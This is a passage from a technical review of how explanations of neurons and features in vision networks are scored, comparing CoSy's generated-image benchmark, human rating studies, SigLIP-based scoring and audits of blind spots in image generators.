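The clearest published case of an evaluator's gap that may have affected a ranking comes from CoSy's benchmark. These are the average AUCs for the hidden units of its six networks.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
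| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN comes last every time and also has the lowest MAD on all six networks. It writes free-form descriptions with a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of image regions. For each unit, it takes the regions that activate the unit most and picks a description $s$ with a high value of $\log p(s \mid \text{regions}) - \lambda \log p(s)$, which rewards descriptions that fit those regions and penalizes generic ones.

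MILAN's explanations include "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns". Kopf and colleagues write that such abstract concepts are hard to draw with a text-to-image model, and that this likely contributed significantly to MILAN's low scores. They still list MILAN in their conclusion among the methods whose explanations "have lower quality". If the text-to-image model is a significant cause of the low scores, the scores can't show how much worse MILAN's explanations are.

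The mixture formula gives a rough estimate of how often the generator would have to fail to account for MILAN's whole deficit. If MILAN's explanations for ResNet18 were as good as INVERT's, they would average 0.93 with accurate images. If failed images score 0.5, MILAN's average of 0.61 means that about a quarter of the images showed the concept. For the ResNet50 trained on Places365, the share is about a third. For the ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, MILAN averaged 0.44, which is below the 0.5 expected even if every image failed. The difference is small enough to be partly chance, but the generator would still have had to fail on practically every image. That seems unlikely unless almost all of MILAN's labels were as abstract as the examples. Most likely, many of the explanations were bad and the generator's failures lowered MILAN's scores further.

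Kopf and colleagues reply that trouble with abstract concepts comes partly from the explanation itself. This reply works well for the label "nothing", which doesn't rule any image in or out. It also works for "similar patterns", which doesn't specify what the patterns are similar to. A person given either label couldn't predict when the unit would activate.

This reply works badly for "white areas", which a simple program could find from the pixel values. The difficulty comes from asking a generator for a "realistic photo of a close up of white areas". The phrase describes only part of a picture, so the model has to fill in the rest. People understand the explanation easily, so it is wrong to treat difficulty in drawing it as a sign that it is hard to understand.

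"White areas" has another disadvantage that perfect drawings wouldn't remove. Many of the control photographs contain white areas too. Suppose that a unit responds to white areas and nothing else, and that it responds equally strongly to generated and real ones. A generated image will then beat every control without white areas, but it will win only about half of its comparisons with the others. If a share $p$ of the control images contains the concept, the AUC is

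$$\mathrm{AUC} = (1-p) + \frac{p}{2} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}.$$

For one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, $p$ is 0.001, so the loss is negligible, which is why removing the true class from the control set made no difference in CoSy's checks. But if 60% of the control photographs contain white areas, a completely correct explanation can't score above 0.70. If the generator also fails on 70% of the images, the score drops to 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56, which is in the middle of MILAN's range. These percentages are invented, and a picture filled with white might activate the unit more than an ordinary photograph, which would raise the score. Still, the example shows that a good explanation of a common, simple pattern can score close to chance.

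A direct test would be to show the units real photographs that people have sorted by MILAN's labels. If "white areas" scored well on those, the generator would be at fault.

Better image models may reduce the problem, but they haven't removed it. *ACVA-Bench* (2026) tested six models on 150 abstract concepts and found that their success depended on the category of concept and that they often didn't clearly distinguish related concepts. The concepts were dictionary words, so the results may not apply to visual phrases such as "white areas".

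### Do low scores in early layers have the same cause?

Kopf and colleagues tested 50 units in each of ResNet18's early layers and took the lower scores there as a sign that explanation methods struggle with those layers. Scores fell for every method, and the drop was clearer in the MAD than in the AUC. If the generator draws the simple patterns of these layers badly, the scores could be misleading in the same way as MILAN's.

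But their examples suggest that the explanations were more to blame for the low scores than the generator was. For units in the second layer, they compared the explanations with feature visualisations, which are images that a program has adjusted to activate a unit as strongly as possible. The visualisations showed simple patterns, while the explanations generally named something more complex. An image model can draw a complex object, so if the unit doesn't respond to the image, the explanation deserves its low score. INVERT could hardly have done better, because it had to choose from the dataset's labels, which were object classes and didn't include patterns such as "diagonal stripes".

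Another explanation for the low scores of FALCON, a method that matches parts of images with captions from the web, is that Kopf and colleagues switched off its filter. The filter normally makes FALCON skip most units, but they needed explanations for 50 per layer. With the filter on, FALCON explained only 7, 5 and 15 units in layers two to four, and its MAD scores were still lower than those of INVERT and CLIP-Dissect.

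So the early-layer result is weaker evidence for this position than the MILAN case. It still leaves open whether CoSy would give a good explanation of an early unit a high score, because the generator might not draw the pattern convincingly. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, found only partial agreement between generated and real images of 41 concepts, many of them textures and materials. The ceiling of $1 - p/2$ also matters more in early layers. If 80% of photographs contain diagonal edges somewhere, a perfect explanation of a diagonal-edge unit might get only 0.60. A worse explanation of a late unit can still score higher, so comparing scores across layers is risky even when the generated images are good.

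### What happens when the evaluator changes

If an evaluator's gaps decide which method wins, changing the evaluator should sometimes change the winner. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reports results that allow a partial test. LINE is an explanation method that itself uses an image generator. A language model proposes a concept, Stable Diffusion XL draws five pictures of it, and LINE records how strongly they activate the unit being explained. The language model receives the scores and proposes another concept. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a summary, LINE returns the concept with the highest average activation.

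A gap can therefore affect the explanation before anyone evaluates it, because LINE can't choose a label that its image model can't draw, even if that label is correct. For one unit, the candidates included "pool table", "weightlifting" and "weighted axis". The image model failed to draw "weighted axis", so that concept had no real chance. "Weightlifting" won, and it may well be the better label.

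CoSy and LINE both generate images with Stable Diffusion XL, which could give LINE an unfair advantage. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore replaced LINE's generator with FLUX but kept CoSy's. Averaged over six combinations of network and training data, LINE's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and its MAD from 3.71 to 3.41. A third score, which uses SigLIP's ratings of real photographs and no generated images, barely changed. The shared generator thus gave LINE a small advantage that had little to do with better explanations.

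The advantage was too small to change the overall ranking, since the best competing method had an average AUC of 0.84. It did reverse one comparison. On the ResNet18 trained on Places365, LINE led CLIP-Dissect with the shared generator, with a MAD of 3.77 against 3.63, but fell behind with FLUX, at 3.51. This is a weak example because LINE's original lead could have been due to chance. The experiment also changed only the generator that LINE used to find explanations. Replacing CoSy's generator would test the evaluator more directly.

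Switching from generated images to SigLIP made a bigger difference. On both networks trained on Places365, LINE had the highest AUC, but Describe-and-Dissect had the highest correlation with SigLIP's ratings. Describe-and-Dissect captions parts of strongly activating images and has a language model summarise the captions. For ResNet50, LINE had an AUC of 0.94 and a correlation of 0.036, while Describe-and-Dissect had 0.84 and 0.057. Across individual units, CoSy's scores for LINE's explanations were only weakly related to the correlations.

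This shows that the choice of evaluation can decide which method wins, but not that the generator's gaps were responsible. The formula changed along with the model, and correlation, unlike the AUC, penalises explanations that are too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that CoSy may favour more specific concepts. SigLIP may also have gaps, so its ranking isn't necessarily correct. To find out which ranking is correct, researchers would need labels that came from neither model.

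## The case for reference answers from outside the evaluator

The third position is that researchers should trust a learned evaluator only to the extent that it reproduces answers they obtained without it. Such answers could settle a disagreement like the one between CoSy and SigLIP. They can come from units whose function is known beforehand, or from people who look at the inputs. Scoring explanations of an untrained network can show that a score is too generous, and comparing two evaluators can reveal a disagreement, but neither check provides the right answer.

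People who defend learned evaluators also test them on labelled data, so the dispute is mostly about how far a good result generalizes. If an image generator does well on ImageNet classes, its defenders also accept its scores for labels like "white areas". Critics want it tested on such labels first.

The reference also has to be the right type. MILAN's developers asked online workers to describe units and measured how similar MILAN's wording was to theirs. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this unreliable because many units do several things or respond to patterns that nobody has a word for, so no single sentence is the correct one to compare with. They prefer to compare an explanation with the unit's activations.

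### Units with a known function

A classifier's output neurons are the easiest units to use, as in CoSy's check of true class names against random ones. For NeuronEval, Oikarinen and colleagues made the test harder by scoring every unit against every explanation in a set. With 1,000 neurons and 1,000 class names, there are a million pairs, of which 1,000 are correct. A good evaluation method should score the correct pairs highest.

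They summarise the result as a "meta-AUPRC", the area under the precision-recall curve for this sorting task. To calculate it, they sort all the pairs by score and go down the list. At each correct pair, they note what share of the pairs so far are correct, and they then average these shares. For example, three units and three explanations make nine pairs. If the correct ones come first, second and fifth, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the meta-AUPRC is 0.87. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking of the million pairs gives about 0.001. Because all units go into one list, a formula also does badly if its scores are generally higher for some units than for others.

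The researchers ran the test in ten settings, covering classifiers of objects and scenes, models that detect features of birds such as wing colour, and the output neurons of two GPT-2 models for the 500 most common tokens. Correlation had the highest average, 0.88. IoU averaged 0.81, CoSy's AUC 0.76 and the mean activation difference (MAD) 0.70. Correlation fell to 0.66 when they calculated it on a top-and-random sample, as Bills and colleagues did. That sample had only 50 inputs, so some of the drop may be noise.

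These averages measure only the formulas, not image generators, because no run used generated images. The concept labels came from the datasets in six settings and from SigLIP in three, and the paper lists both sources for the remaining one. The runs also computed MAD as a plain difference, whereas CoSy divides that difference by a standard deviation.

However, the runs do include a test of SigLIP. In three cases, the researchers scored the same units once with the dataset's labels and once with SigLIP's.

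| Formula | Object classes: dataset / SigLIP | Classes and broad categories: dataset / SigLIP | Scenes: dataset / SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.94 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.83 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| CoSy's AUC | 0.94 / 0.85 | 0.81 / 0.54 | 0.89 / 0.69 |
| MAD | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.96 / 0.83 |

On ImageNet's object classes, replacing the labels with SigLIP barely lowers the correlation. The drop is much larger when the set also includes 400 broader categories, and it is larger on scenes too. A researcher who had checked SigLIP only on object classes would therefore have overestimated how well it works elsewhere. SigLIP's errors may not account for the whole drop, because the output neurons were trained on the dataset's labels, including any mistakes and arbitrary boundaries in them. This gives those labels an advantage over any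 outside judge.

The table also shows that a metric's performance depends heavily on which wrong answers are in the set. The MAD is nearly perfect on object classes but does far worse when broader categories are added. The missing-labels test probably detects this same weakness, since "poodle" can get as high a MAD as "dog" for a unit that responds to dogs. A test with few overlapping labels, such as CoSy's check against random class names, can't reveal it.

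### Human ratings beyond the top activations

Tests on units whose function is already known can't establish whether a free-form explanation of a hidden unit is right, but people can label which images fit almost any explanation. Most rating studies show people only the highest-activating inputs, so they measure only recall and miss explanations that are too broad or that fail for weaker activations.

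To measure correlation instead, researchers need labels for the whole dataset, because a small random sample can easily miss a class. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs, 50 of each class. A random sample of 180 has a more than 80% chance of containing none from a given class, and without any, the correlation can't be estimated.

In their 2025 crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues solved this with importance sampling, which picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The correlation is the average of $\bar a_i \bar c_i$ over all $N$ images, where $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ are the rescaled activation and concept label for image $i$. Images for which this product is large matter most. The labels aren't known in advance, so SigLIP supplies a guess, $\tilde c_i$. In the 2026 version of the study, Oikarinen picks image $i$ with probability

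$$q_i = 0.8\,\frac{|\bar a_i\,\tilde c_i|}{\sum_j |\bar a_j\,\tilde c_j|} + \frac{0.2}{N},$$

and people then label the chosen images, $S$. The estimated correlation is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1/N}{q_i}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i .$$

An image that was ten times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random sample counts a tenth as much. The term $0.2/N$ gives every image some chance of being picked and prevents any image from counting more than five times as much as it would in a random sample.

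Here SigLIP helps choose the questions, but people answer them. If SigLIP doesn't recognise a concept, the estimate becomes noisier, but the correction keeps it right on average. Oikarinen tested this on 2,048 ResNet-50 units, labelling each with the ImageNet class or broader category that fitted it best. For the 1,059 units whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly (AUC of at least 0.99), guided sampling reduced the average error of the estimated correlation from 68% to 9%. For the 217 units where SigLIP was close to guessing (AUC below 0.6), the error was 27% with or without guided sampling.

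Those 217 units are also some of the clearest evidence of coverage gaps in a learned evaluator. They make up 11% of the total, although several may share a concept. The labels came from ImageNet, on which SigLIP does well overall. Only a comparison with labels from outside SigLIP could have identified these units.

Raters also make mistakes, so the researchers combined several ratings of each image with Bayes' rule. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before anyone has looked, that the image shows the concept, and $\eta$ the share of ratings that are wrong. After $y$ raters have said yes and $n$ have said no, the odds that the concept is present are

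$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{y-n}.$$

In the 2025 version, importance sampling cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30, and this way of combining ratings cut the number of ratings by a factor of about 5. In the 2026 version, those factors are about 13 and 3. The raters' measured error rate is also higher, 23% instead of 13%, in a test with ten units instead of five.

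Letting SigLIP set $\pi$ separately for each image saved the most ratings, but it also reintroduces errors where SigLIP fails to recognize a concept. Suppose three raters all say that an image shows the concept, and the error rate is 23%. If $\pi$ is 5% for every image, the probability that they are right is 66%. If SigLIP rates the concept as almost certainly absent and sets $\pi$ to 0.1%, that probability falls below 4%, so the raters' agreement isn't enough to outweigh SigLIP's estimate.

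### Which explanations the raters preferred

Oikarinen had workers rate explanations from five methods for 100 units in each of two networks, with 180 images per explanation and three raters per image. The methods were CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA and Linear Explanations. In MAIA, a language model runs its own experiments on a unit before explaining it. Linear Explanations can describe a unit as a weighted sum, such as 3 × "dog" + 2 × "cat", but had to use a single concept here. These are the average correlations, calculated once with the same $\pi$ for every image and once with SigLIP's $\pi$.

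| Method | ResNet-50, same $\pi$ | ResNet-50, SigLIP's $\pi$ | ViT-B/16, same $\pi$ | ViT-B/16, SigLIP's $\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first every time. The researchers think this is because it was the only method designed to fit the whole range of a unit's activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which rely on language models, sometimes wrote the best explanation of a unit, but their explanations varied more in quality and tended to be too specific.

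The size of Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect depends on SigLIP. On ViT-B/16, the lead was 0.008 without SigLIP's probabilities and 0.088 with them. Without them, the lead wasn't statistically significant on either network, although Linear Explanations' leads over the other three methods were. The version of Linear Explanations in the study also used SigLIP to choose its concepts, so an error in SigLIP can both produce a wrong explanation and raise that explanation's score. Oikarinen got similar results after replacing SigLIP with SigLIP 2, but a newer model from the same family may well have the same weaknesses. The results without SigLIP's probabilities are the better reference, and they support the more modest claim that Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were the best two methods.

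### Do people agree with CoSy?

Only CLIP-Dissect and INVERT appear in both this study and CoSy's main benchmark. On ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the two methods scored almost the same in both evaluations. On ViT-B/16, INVERT scored clearly higher in CoSy (an AUC of 0.89 against 0.78), while the raters preferred CLIP-Dissect (0.093 against 0.064). Each of the raters' averages has a standard error of about 0.014, so their preference could be chance. But CLIP-Dissect also scored higher (0.185 against 0.134) when Oikarinen evaluated the same layer with SigLIP, and for these two methods that result covers all 3,072 units.

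This reversal isn't good evidence of a gap in CoSy's image generator. INVERT chooses the label with the highest AUC, and CoSy scores that label with the same formula, while the study with human raters used their labels to calculate a correlation. The two studies may also have examined different units. To isolate the generator's effect, researchers would have to calculate the AUC from human labels.

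The raters never saw MILAN's explanations, though MILAN would be the most interesting comparison because its low CoSy scores may partly reflect the generator's trouble with abstract labels. To save money, the researchers first scored eight methods with SigLIP, and MILAN came last on both networks, with 0.092 and 0.019. This is some evidence that its explanations really are worse, since no generated images were involved. It also means that a learned evaluator's scores determined which methods people judged.

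Labels from other datasets offer a further check. For each class name in three image collections, Oikarinen found the ResNet-50 unit whose explanation was closest in meaning. Better explanations should pick out units that are better at recognising the classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the average AUC was 0.79 for Linear Explanations, 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for Describe-and-Dissect. On Places365, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect tied at 0.73, and INVERT came last with 0.68. A text model did the matching, but the final scores came from real labels, and the best two methods were the same ones the raters preferred.

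### A human test of SAE explanations

Human checks can also support a learned evaluator. He, Zhao and colleagues (*SAEExplainer*, 2026) trained a language model to explain SAE features from the features' own vectors. The model proposed several explanations for each feature, and a second language model wrote short texts based on each one. The researchers then trained the explainer to prefer explanations whose texts activated the feature more strongly.

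They scored the finished explainer in a similar way. A language model wrote ten sentences from each explanation, and the score was the share of sentences that reached at least half of the feature's highest recorded activation. SAEExplainer beat four other sources of explanations on all six layers tested. It may have done so simply because it had learned to write explanations that suit text generators, although the researchers used different prompts for training and testing to reduce that risk.

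So the researchers also asked three people to use the explanations. For each feature, a person read an explanation and chose which of two texts was more likely to activate the feature. One text activated it strongly, and the other was similar in meaning but didn't activate it at all. The researchers hid the names of the methods and shuffled the order of the texts. Each person judged 50 features, so guessing would give about 25 correct answers.

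| Source of the explanation | Average correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 |
| Neuronpedia's default explanations | 31.00 |

Neuronpedia is a public website of feature explanations, and the Claude and GPT-5 explanations also came from it. Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

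The order is almost the same as under the automated score, which also put Claude ahead of GPT-5 on every layer. Only the last two methods changed places, and they differ by two correct answers out of 150. The generator's ranking therefore seems sound here, and SAEExplainer's high scores don't come only from adapting to it. But SAEExplainer's lead over Claude, 131 correct answers to 122, could easily be chance.

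The test used only strongly activating texts, so it provides little evidence about weaker activations. That matters because training on activation scores may make explanations too narrow. He et al. found that letting the explainer choose among more candidates raised its score with the text generator but lowered its score on a test of the feature's effect on the model's output. They suggest that choosing the explanation with the highest activation narrows the explanation's meaning.

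### How good are the reference answers?

Human raters can be unreliable too. Oikarinen measured agreement among online workers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 explanations and 0.19 for ViT-B/16. Some of the disagreement came from the explanations, since MAIA sometimes answered "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't look for in a photograph. But even on ten units with fairly clear concepts, agreement was only 0.40 among the workers, compared with 0.77 among three of the researchers.

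SigLIP alone was as accurate as about 800 human ratings per explanation, so it measured an average explanation better than the 540 ratings the main study paid for. Oikarinen recommends using SigLIP alone when the budget covers fewer than 100 ratings per explanation, combining it with human ratings up to 1,000, and using human ratings alone beyond that.

This is a strong argument for learned evaluators, but the comparison used ImageNet concepts, which suit SigLIP. It also averaged over units, and an average can be high even if the model is close to guessing on some concepts. Human raters have gaps in their knowledge too. Oikarinen warns that online workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require expertise, so specialised explanations may need expert raters.

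Tests on known units can rule out a scoring method but can't prove that it works, because known units are unusual. Most are output neurons trained to match a label, whereas hidden units are often messier. One ResNet-50 unit in the human study, for example, responds to both trains and invertebrates. Oikarinen and colleagues accept that hidden units may behave differently and caution against relying too strongly on their results for known units. Still, there is no reason to trust a method on hidden units if it fails on the easier known ones.

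A unit's function may also be known only roughly. Two of NeuronEval's settings used the same 112 bird features. One used units from a network trained to detect these features, and the other used simple detectors that researchers had added to an existing image model. Accuracy on the features was 97% for the trained network and 90% for the added detectors. Correlation's meta-AUPRC was 0.89 for the network and 0.47 for the detectors. Some of that difference is probably because the added detectors don't quite detect the features they are labeled with, so a low meta-AUPRC doesn't always mean that the scoring method is bad.

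The remaining objection is that labelled datasets have fixed vocabularies and human raters cost too much to check every feature. Researchers can address this by having people rate a sample that covers each kind of concept, such as objects, colours and textures, and then using the learned evaluator for the kinds on which it agrees with people. At the $2.16 per explanation in Oikarinen's study, human ratings of MILAN's labels for all 300 units in CoSy's main benchmark would cost about $650.

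## Do image generators fail on concepts that matter?

Human ratings of MILAN's labels would show how well an image generator draws the concepts MILAN named, but they wouldn't reveal failures on concepts nobody thought to test. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures without starting from a list of labels.

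### Finding gaps without a list of concepts

They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B, a collection of images from the web, and used each caption to generate a picture with four models trained on that collection: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They ran all the pictures, real and generated, through DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images, and used an SAE to split its activations into 32,000 features. Each feature stands for a visual concept, and its activation measures how strongly that concept appears in a picture.

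For each concept $k$, they calculated an "energy difference":

$$\delta(k)=\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}[\xi_k(x')]-\mathbb{E}_{x}[\xi_k(x)]\big).$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the feature's activation, $x'$ is a generated picture, $x$ is a real one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the set. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two averages to a value between 0 and 1, so a concept that is equally strong in both sets gets 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if $\delta$ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Both thresholds correspond to a difference of about 2.2. For example, a concept that averages 3.0 in the real pictures and 0.5 in the generated ones has a $\delta$ of 0.08 and counts as suppressed.

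The formula ignores how strong a concept usually is, so it can miss complete failures. If a rare concept averages 0.5 across the real pictures and is absent from the generated ones, its $\delta$ is 0.38, far from the threshold. The formula also doesn't measure how often a generator fails when asked for the concept by name, the rate that lowers a CoSy score in the mixture formula.

The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included wood backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. Some omissions occurred in only one model, such as Kandinsky leaving out a pan that the other three generated. But all four failed to reproduce solid white on documents, even when the caption referred to it. This makes it more plausible that CoSy's generator partly caused the low score of a label like "white areas". The evidence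 is indirect, because blank paper is a narrower concept and CoSy used Stable Diffusion XL, which wasn't in this audit.

Exaggerated concepts can raise a score that should be low. Suppose a unit responds to wood grain and someone has labelled it "coffee mug". If the generator puts most of its mugs on wooden tables, the wrong label will score well.

Using a second generator would expose some of these problems. The $\delta$ values of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which have similar designs and training, correlated at 0.82. Stable Diffusion 1.5's values correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. A generator from another family is therefore a better check than a newer version of the same one. It would help less with exaggerated concepts, since Bohacek and colleagues found no clear case of only one model exaggerating a concept.

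Rare concepts also differed more between the real and generated pictures than common ones did, which is a problem for evaluating specialised explanations. However, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned on human preferences produced pictures whose concepts were closer to those in the real ones, so further training can shrink the gaps. The four models are also older than FLUX, and FLUX may not share their particular failures.

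### What the audit can't settle

Web captions rarely mention everything in a picture. If a photograph shows a garden with a bird feeder and the caption mentions only the garden, a generator that leaves out the feeder hasn't made a mistake. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that vague captions explain some of the largest differences between individual pictures. CoSy, by contrast, names the concept in its prompt, and a generator that seldom adds bird feeders unprompted may still draw one on request. The suppressed concepts are therefore only possible failures, and someone still has to request each one by name and check the results.

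The detector is a trained model too. Bohacek and colleagues note that their method will miss any concept that DINOv2 or the SAE represents poorly. SAE features also have no names, so a label such as "bird feeder" is itself an explanation of a unit and could be wrong.

DINOv2 might respond less strongly to generated pictures in general, which would make well-drawn concepts look suppressed. For all four generators, the $\delta$ values had a longer tail on the suppressed side than on the exaggerated side. This could be because the generators tend to leave things out or because DINOv2 is less sensitive to their pictures.

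### Do networks respond to generated images as they do to photographs?

CoSy has the same potential problem, because it compares a unit's activations on generated images with its activations on photographs. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) tested how much this difference matters for networks that classify scenes. They trained an InceptionV3 network on SUN2012, a set of photographs with objects marked by people, and studied the 64 units in its last hidden layer. For 25 of these units, they had labels, such as "bathtub" or "skyscraper", already checked against images from the web.

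Each test photograph had two generated counterparts. Stable Diffusion XL generated one from only the type of scene and a list of the marked objects. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated the other by slightly altering the photograph, using the same list. A later experiment repeated the test with a different network, ResNet50V2, on scenes from the ADE20K dataset, and also used FLUX.

The fairest comparison uses only units whose concept appears in the photograph, according to the human labels. The table shows how often the photograph activated such a unit more strongly than the photograph's generated counterpart did. If networks responded to both images equally, the figure would be about 50%.

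| Photographs and network | Generator | Generated from text alone | Generated from text and photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN2012, InceptionV3 | Stable Diffusion | 65.7% | 74.0% |
| ADE20K, ResNet50V2 | Stable Diffusion | 71.8% | 53.6% |
| ADE20K, ResNet50V2 | FLUX | 69.2% | 57.2% |

The results for text alone are consistent, and FLUX is not meaningfully better than Stable Diffusion XL. The results for altered photographs vary much more. Sen Sarma and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion 1.5 visibly distorted some low-resolution photographs, which may explain the 74%.

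They also report much larger figures for SUN2012, 95.9% and 92.4%, for units that the photograph had activated to at least 80% of their maximum. The choice of units inflates these figures. A unit already near its maximum can hardly go higher, so almost any change to the picture will lower its activation. When the researchers merely compressed the photographs as a control, the originals still activated units chosen this way more strongly in 68% of cases, and with a mild blur they did so in 75%. For units chosen by concept, the same changes gave 48% and 51%, as expected if the changes made no difference.

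Activation of the strongly activated units fell more often with generated images than with compressed or blurred ones. But a picture generated from text shows a new scene, and a second real photograph of a similar room would also have activated many of these units less. Comparing pairs of real photographs with the same objects would show how much of the drop is due to image generation.

Even the 66% to 72% for text alone has two possible causes. The network may respond less to generated bathtubs, which would be a general problem with synthetic images, or the generator may have left the bathtub out of a crowded room, which would be a failure to draw what the prompt asked for. The effect also varies between units. On SUN2012, 42 of the 64 units responded less on average to pictures generated from text, and the other 22 did not.

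Kopf and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction for ImageNet output neurons, which responded slightly more to generated images. Both results can be right. CoSy uses a prompt for a close-up of one object, which suits a neuron trained to recognise that object, while a photograph may show the object half hidden in a corner. Sen Sarma and colleagues studied hidden units and used prompts for whole rooms with long lists of contents. CoSy's benchmark scores hidden units but uses close-ups of objects for most of its networks, so neither experiment matches it exactly.

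The size of the effect suggests that it would seldom ruin a score. The bathtub unit had a median activation of 4.79 on web images of bathtubs and 0.05 on other images. Across the concept-matched pairs, the median drop in activation with text-generated pictures was 0.70. After a drop that size, the bathtub unit would still respond far more to a generated bathtub than to most photographs, and its AUC would barely change. Less selective units are more vulnerable. One unit labelled "car" had medians of 1.84 on car images and 0.81 on other images, so the same drop would remove about two thirds of the gap between them.

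### A score that uses only generated images

Researchers can avoid comparing generated images with photographs by leaving out the photographs. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, did this in an adaptation of CoSy. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 40 images for every label in a fixed vocabulary and measured a unit's average activation on each label's images. A label with an average of $a$ gets the score

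$$\phi=\frac{a-a_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}}-a_{\text{low}}},$$

where $a_{\text{low}}$ and $a_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest averages for any label in the vocabulary. A score of 1 means that no other label's images activate the unit more. If image generation weakened a unit's response by the same amount or the same proportion for every label, $\phi$ wouldn't change at all.

The ranking of labels can change if the generator draws one label worse than the others. Suppose good pictures of stripes give a unit an average activation of 10, pictures of zebras give 6, and the least suitable label gives 0. Scaled from 0 to 1, "striped texture" scores 1 and "zebra" scores 0.6. If poor pictures of stripes lower their average to 4, "zebra" scores 1 and "striped texture" scores 0.67. This is a realistic concern because Stable Diffusion 1.5 is one of the four generators in the audit by Bohacek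 and colleagues.

Dreyer and colleagues compared their own labelling method, SemanticLens, with INVERT and CLIP-Dissect on three vocabularies. In the last feature layer of ResNet101v2, the three methods scored between 0.74 and 0.81 with ImageNet class names, between 0.44 and 0.59 with Broden's labels, which include colours and textures, and between 0.28 and 0.51 with labels for objects and their parts. Worse generated images of parts and textures could explain some of this drop, but they can't easily explain INVERT's fall from first place to last, because all three methods chose from the same labels each time. The methods' own weaknesses are a more likely reason for the change in ranking. For instance, SemanticLens crops its example images to the relevant region, which helps it detect small parts.

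In the first layers of another network, even randomly chosen labels scored about 0.5, because no label's images stood out from the rest. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that the vocabularies didn't suit these layers. Unconvincing pictures of simple textures would have a similar effect, so the cause is ambiguous, as it is in CoSy's results for early layers.

The test covered only networks trained on ImageNet, although Dreyer and colleagues also used SemanticLens to examine a network that detects skin cancer. An error in explaining that network could matter far more than an error in explaining how a network recognizes coffee mugs. But Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that fields such as medical and satellite imaging may lack good image generators. Generated images may therefore be least reliable for the explanations that most need checking.

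### Choosing and scoring explanations with the same kind of image

LINE raises a different problem, because it also uses generated images to choose its explanations. It will choose some concepts partly because of something the generator adds to the picture, such as the wooden table under the mug. When CoSy later scores the chosen concept with images from the same generator, the table appears again and raises that score too, so the evaluation is circular.

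In the earlier comparison, LINE kept most of its lead when it searched with FLUX while CoSy still used Stable Diffusion XL. This rules out a large advantage from using the same model as CoSy. LINE could still benefit from biases that most generators share, and the audit found that all four models tended to exaggerate the same concepts.

Comparing LINE with a version that skips the search gives a better indication. LINE starts with ten ImageNet class names for each unit, five that did best on real photographs and five chosen at random. The simpler version still uses generated images, but only to pick the best of these ten names. If the search finds better explanations, it should also raise a score that doesn't involve generated images. The table compares the two versions on CoSy's AUC and on the correlation between a unit's activations and SigLIP's ratings of real photographs.

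| Network and training data | AUC: starting labels / full search | Correlation: starting labels / full search |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.063 / 0.057 |
| ResNet18, Places365 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.041 / 0.051 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.077 / 0.081 |
| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.026 / 0.036 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.031 / 0.026 |
| DINOv3, LVD-1689M | 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.035 / 0.032 |

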